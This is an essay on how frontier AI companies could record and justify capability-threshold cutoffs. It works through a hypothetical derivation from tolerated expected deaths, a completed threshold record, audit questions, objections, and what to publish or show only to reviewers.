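| Withheld | What the public copy omits, why, and who has seen it |

Before the test, the author fills in everything except the measured value and gives a dated copy to someone outside the company. After the test, the author adds the measured value, applies the decision rule and writes the determination. If the company later changes the cutoff, the author adds a new version and leaves the old one in place.

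Some fields need only a sentence, such as Koessler and colleagues' disclosure that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company. If the cutoff is a word such as "significantly", the writer can describe one result that would count and one that would not. If nobody knows why the company chose a cutoff, the writer should say so rather than invent a reason that later readers would waste effort checking.

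### Starting from a tolerated harm

The reasons are the hardest field to fill in. Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerable level of risk first and using it to help set the capability threshold. They argue that this lets risks as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons share a unit, such as expected deaths. Without a shared unit, a company may allow far more harm from one capability than from another without noticing. They also argue that a risk threshold ties risk estimates to decisions, so a company can't simply ignore them. And because the threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it can stay the same as safeguards improve.

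The main argument against the proposal is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company could exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate that looks rigorous. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody estimates the total alone. Setting a tolerable risk also requires value judgements, but Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these implicitly whenever they release a model.

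They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that its risk estimate suggests is too lax, because the model has large benefits or the estimate is unreliable. This is reasonable while the estimates are so poor, but it leaves room for the motivated reasoning that risk thresholds are supposed to prevent. Companies would have less room for this reasoning if they had to record each time they overrode an estimate, and why.

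Later work has mostly supported the idea and found that companies were not following it. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind, so each had set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. The paper proposes a short-term compromise in which companies describe the severity of harm with scenarios and quantify only the probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no explicit link between OpenAI's capability thresholds and its definition of severe harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) builds on the proposal with Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Ziosi and colleagues still list the connection between acceptable risk and actual harm as an open problem.

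### A hypothetical derivation

Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that 0.1% of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100 a year.

In most years nobody would die, but about once a decade an attack would kill 1,000 people. If a company decides to tolerate 50 more expected deaths a year because of its model, the success rate can rise 1.5-fold. If it tolerates 25 more, the rate can rise 1.25-fold. In general,

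cutoff = 1 + (tolerated extra deaths / expected deaths without the model).

The number of attempts, the success rate and the deaths per success are estimates that evidence could correct, while the tolerated number of extra deaths is a choice.

The company can't measure a 0.1% success rate directly. Even if staging attacks were safe and legal, 10,000 attempts would produce only about ten successes. It therefore tests novices on a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. The procedure is completed by 52 of the 130 novices with only the internet and 68 of the 130 who also have the model. The success rate is 1.3 times as high with the model, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.7.

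| Figure compared with the cutoff | Cutoff 1.5 (50 more deaths) | Cutoff 1.25 (25 more deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, 1.3 | Passes | Fails |
| Upper end of the interval, 1.7 | Fails | Fails |

If the company uses the point estimate, the result depends on how many deaths it tolerates, but the model fails either way if the company uses the upper end. A trial with about 500 people per group could bring the upper end below 1.5 if the ratio stayed the same. No trial of any size would bring it below 1.25 unless the ratio fell.

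Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would require the upper-bound rule. An authority would first publish an acceptable failure rate, and a system would pass only if the upper bound on its measured failure rate was no higher. The acceptable rate and its justification would go into the certification record, where people affected by the system could contest them. Levy and Perl designed the method for accidental disturbances, such as glare on a car's camera, not for deliberate attacks, so their statistics don't carry over to weapons. A company could still set the cutoff before testing and then compare it with the upper bound on the measured result.

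The derivation also depends on assumptions that the trial didn't test. One is that the success rate rises by the same factor for a whole attack as for a single procedure. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an attack needs all five and the model raises the success rate of each by a factor of 1.3, the overall rate rises 3.7-fold (1.3<sup>5</sup>). To keep the overall rise below a factor of 1.5, the success rate of each stage could rise by only about 8%.

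Another assumption is that the model doesn't lead more people to try. If it increases attempts by 20%, a 1.3-fold rise in success gives 120 × 0.0013 × 1,000 = 156 expected deaths. That is 56 more than before, which exceeds the company's tolerance of 50 even though the model passed on the point estimate.

Comparing the tolerance with limits in other industries is a useful check. Fifty extra expected deaths a year are equivalent to one extra attack every 20 years that kills 1,000 people, or a yearly probability of about 5%. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The hypothetical company's tolerance is 50,000 times the highest of these limits. The comparison is rough, because the limits apply to activities such as transporting dangerous goods, but a company that found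 such a gap should explain it.

Using expected deaths also treats one disaster that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that each kill one, and some regulators don't accept this. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and one in a billion a year for an accident that kills 1,000, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be 10,000 times less likely.

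The total number of deaths a company tolerates also depends on which threats each tolerance covers. A company that tolerated 50 extra deaths from each of biological, chemical and cyber attacks would tolerate 150 in total. It also can't reuse the ratio of 1.5 for a more common threat, because where 1,000 people a year already die, a 1.5-fold rise means 500 more deaths.

### The completed record

The hypothetical company could fill in the form like this.

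| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and method | Share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the model and the internet, divided by the share with the internet alone |
| Value and uncertainty | 1.3 (68 of 130 against 52 of 130), 95% interval 1.0 to 1.7. The interval doesn't cover doubt about whether one procedure represents a whole attack |
| Cutoff | 1.5 |
| Setter | A committee of five employees, on March 3, six weeks before the trial. All five own company shares |
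| Reasons | We tolerate 50 expected deaths a year on top of an estimated 100. We rejected 25 (cutoff 1.25) because four of us thought the model's medical benefits justified the difference. One disagreed |
| Decision rule | The upper end of the interval must be below the cutoff. A missing result counts as a failure |
| Consequence | General release if the model passes, access for vetted laboratories only if it fails |
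| Earlier versions | 2.0 until March 3, when new evidence raised the estimate from 50 attempts a year to 100 |
| Withheld | The procedure and the source of the estimate of attempts. A government institute has seen both |

The company's determination would read, "We cannot rule out that the model has reached our cutoff, so we will offer it only to vetted laboratories." A reader who thinks 50 extra deaths is far too many can see that the stricter cutoff would have had the same consequence for this model. The disagreement over the tolerance would matter if a larger trial lowered the upper end to 1.4.

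### What an auditor should check

An auditor can start by covering up the determination and working it out again from the other fields. If two auditors get different answers, the decision rule is probably unclear. McCaslin and colleagues tested their own standard in a similar way, asking five people to score two recent model reports with a nearly final version and then clarifying the wording. The auditor can then go through five questions.

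| Question | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Could any result trigger the cutoff? | The cutoff is a ratio of 3, but 40% of the comparison group succeed, so the ratio can't exceed 2.5 |
| Did the company fix the cutoff before it saw the result? | The cutoff was 1.25 before the trial, and the company raised it to 1.5 after a result of 1.3 |
| Is the baseline the same as before? | The comparison group had only the internet last year and has last year's model this year |
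| Does "not reached" rest on a test? | The report states "not reached" for a threat, but the record has no value for it |
| Does the setter gain from the result? | The committee's bonuses depend on the release date, and nobody independent reviewed the cutoff |

The first question also applies in the other direction, because some cutoffs are so strict that no practical test can show that a system meets them. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary sample size in advance, for example for a failure probability of one in a billion and a confidence level of 99%. In its standard form, the inequality requires about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> samples for a margin that small. Even a simpler calculation that assumes no failures requires 4.6 billion. An auditor who does this calculation first can avoid running a futile test.

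A company can have a legitimate reason to change a cutoff. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), capability thresholds will probably change as society adapts to more capable AI, and companies should reassess them regularly. The auditor should look for evidence that would have justified the change regardless of the model's score, such as a new estimate of the number of attackers. If the change came after the result, the company can apply the old cutoff to the current model and the new one to the next.

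Changes to the baseline are easier to miss. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each step looks small while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose three successive models each raise the success rate 1.3-fold over the previous one. Each point estimate stays below a cutoff of 1.5, but together the models raise the rate 2.2-fold, or about 120 extra deaths a year in the hypothetical example. An auditor can catch this by asking for the result against both the oldest and the newest baseline in the record.

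Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies use competitors' models as the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

"Not reached" should mean that the company ran a suitable test and the result fell on the safe side of the cutoff under the decision rule. If the company never ran the test, or the model refused to answer, "not tested" or "inconclusive" is more accurate, and the decision rule should state what follows from each. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to disclose which safeguards were active during a test and how far refusals affected the result.

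If the person who chose a cutoff has a financial interest in the result, there is good reason to ask for a second opinion on the tolerance, because there is no measurement to correct a biased choice. The cutoff may still be sensible, and almost everyone who understands a company's models well enough to choose one works for the company or has some other connection to it.

A record can pass all five checks and still contain a bad cutoff. McCaslin and colleagues similarly note that a company can fully meet their standard with a badly flawed evaluation. An auditor should therefore give two opinions, one on whether the record is complete and accurate, and one on whether the cutoff is reasonable.

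### Objections to keeping such a record

People already bargain over cutoffs, as California's lawmakers did over their revenue figure, and a company that admits it chose its cutoff may encourage more bargaining. The sales team may want 1.6 and a campaign group 1.2. If the company records how it derived the cutoff, the sales team would have to argue that 60 extra deaths are tolerable or that one of the estimates is wrong, which is harder than asking for a slightly higher number. The record won't stop a powerful executive from winning the argument, but outsiders will be able to see when the company moved the cutoff and what reason it gave.

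The objection about false precision is stronger. A cutoff of 1.5 is less exact than it looks because it comes from guesses. Suppose the true number of attempts is between 30 and 300 and the true success rate is between 0.03% and 0.3%. Expected deaths without the model would then be between 9 and 900 a year, and a tolerance of 50 would give a cutoff between 1.06 and 6.6. With a range this wide, the company has in effect picked 1.5 by judgement, and it should say so in the record and include the range. This uncertainty is also the best argument for letting risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them.

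The calculation is still useful because it shows which guess matters most, which a company would not learn by simply announcing a cutoff of 1.5. If better intelligence narrowed the estimated number of attempts to between 80 and 120, the range of cutoffs would shrink to between 1.14 and 3.1. Most of the remaining range would come from uncertainty about the success rate, so the company would know to study that next.

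Keeping the record takes some staff time, but much less than the tests do. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their own criteria and found a few sentences were enough for many of them. They also think a clear template might save companies time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares their standard with three model reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to follow. The expensive part of a threshold record is the risk model behind the reasons, but a company can reuse it for later models. OpenAI has argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). A threshold record would be a small part of that documentation. A small developer that can't afford a risk model can write "chosen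 by judgement" and name the people who made the judgement.

### What to publish and what to show only to a reviewer

Disclosure could also help attackers or rivals, but the risk depends on which field of the record is disclosed. A company has little reason to hide a cutoff or its decision rule, as with the pass marks in bank stress tests. It can nearly always publish the measured value with its interval, the cutoff, the decision rule, the consequence and the earlier versions. It can also publish the roles and interests of the people who set the cutoff, though it may reasonably withhold the names of junior staff.

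Publishing the method and the reasons requires more care. Test questions should stay private, and a full risk model might show which stages of an attack usually defeat novices. Estimates of how many groups are attempting attacks may come from secret intelligence. The company can publish a summary of the method, the tolerated harm and the rejected alternatives, and show the rest only to an outside reviewer.

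McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. The statement is most useful if the reviewer specifies what it saw and whether it reached the same determination, because a reviewer could truthfully write "We reviewed the confidential material" even if it thought the cutoff was indefensible.

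The reviewer should also state whether the withheld evidence makes the model look more or less dangerous than the public evidence does. A company can rarely claim that this statement would help an attacker. If the company blocks it, readers should rely less on the determination.
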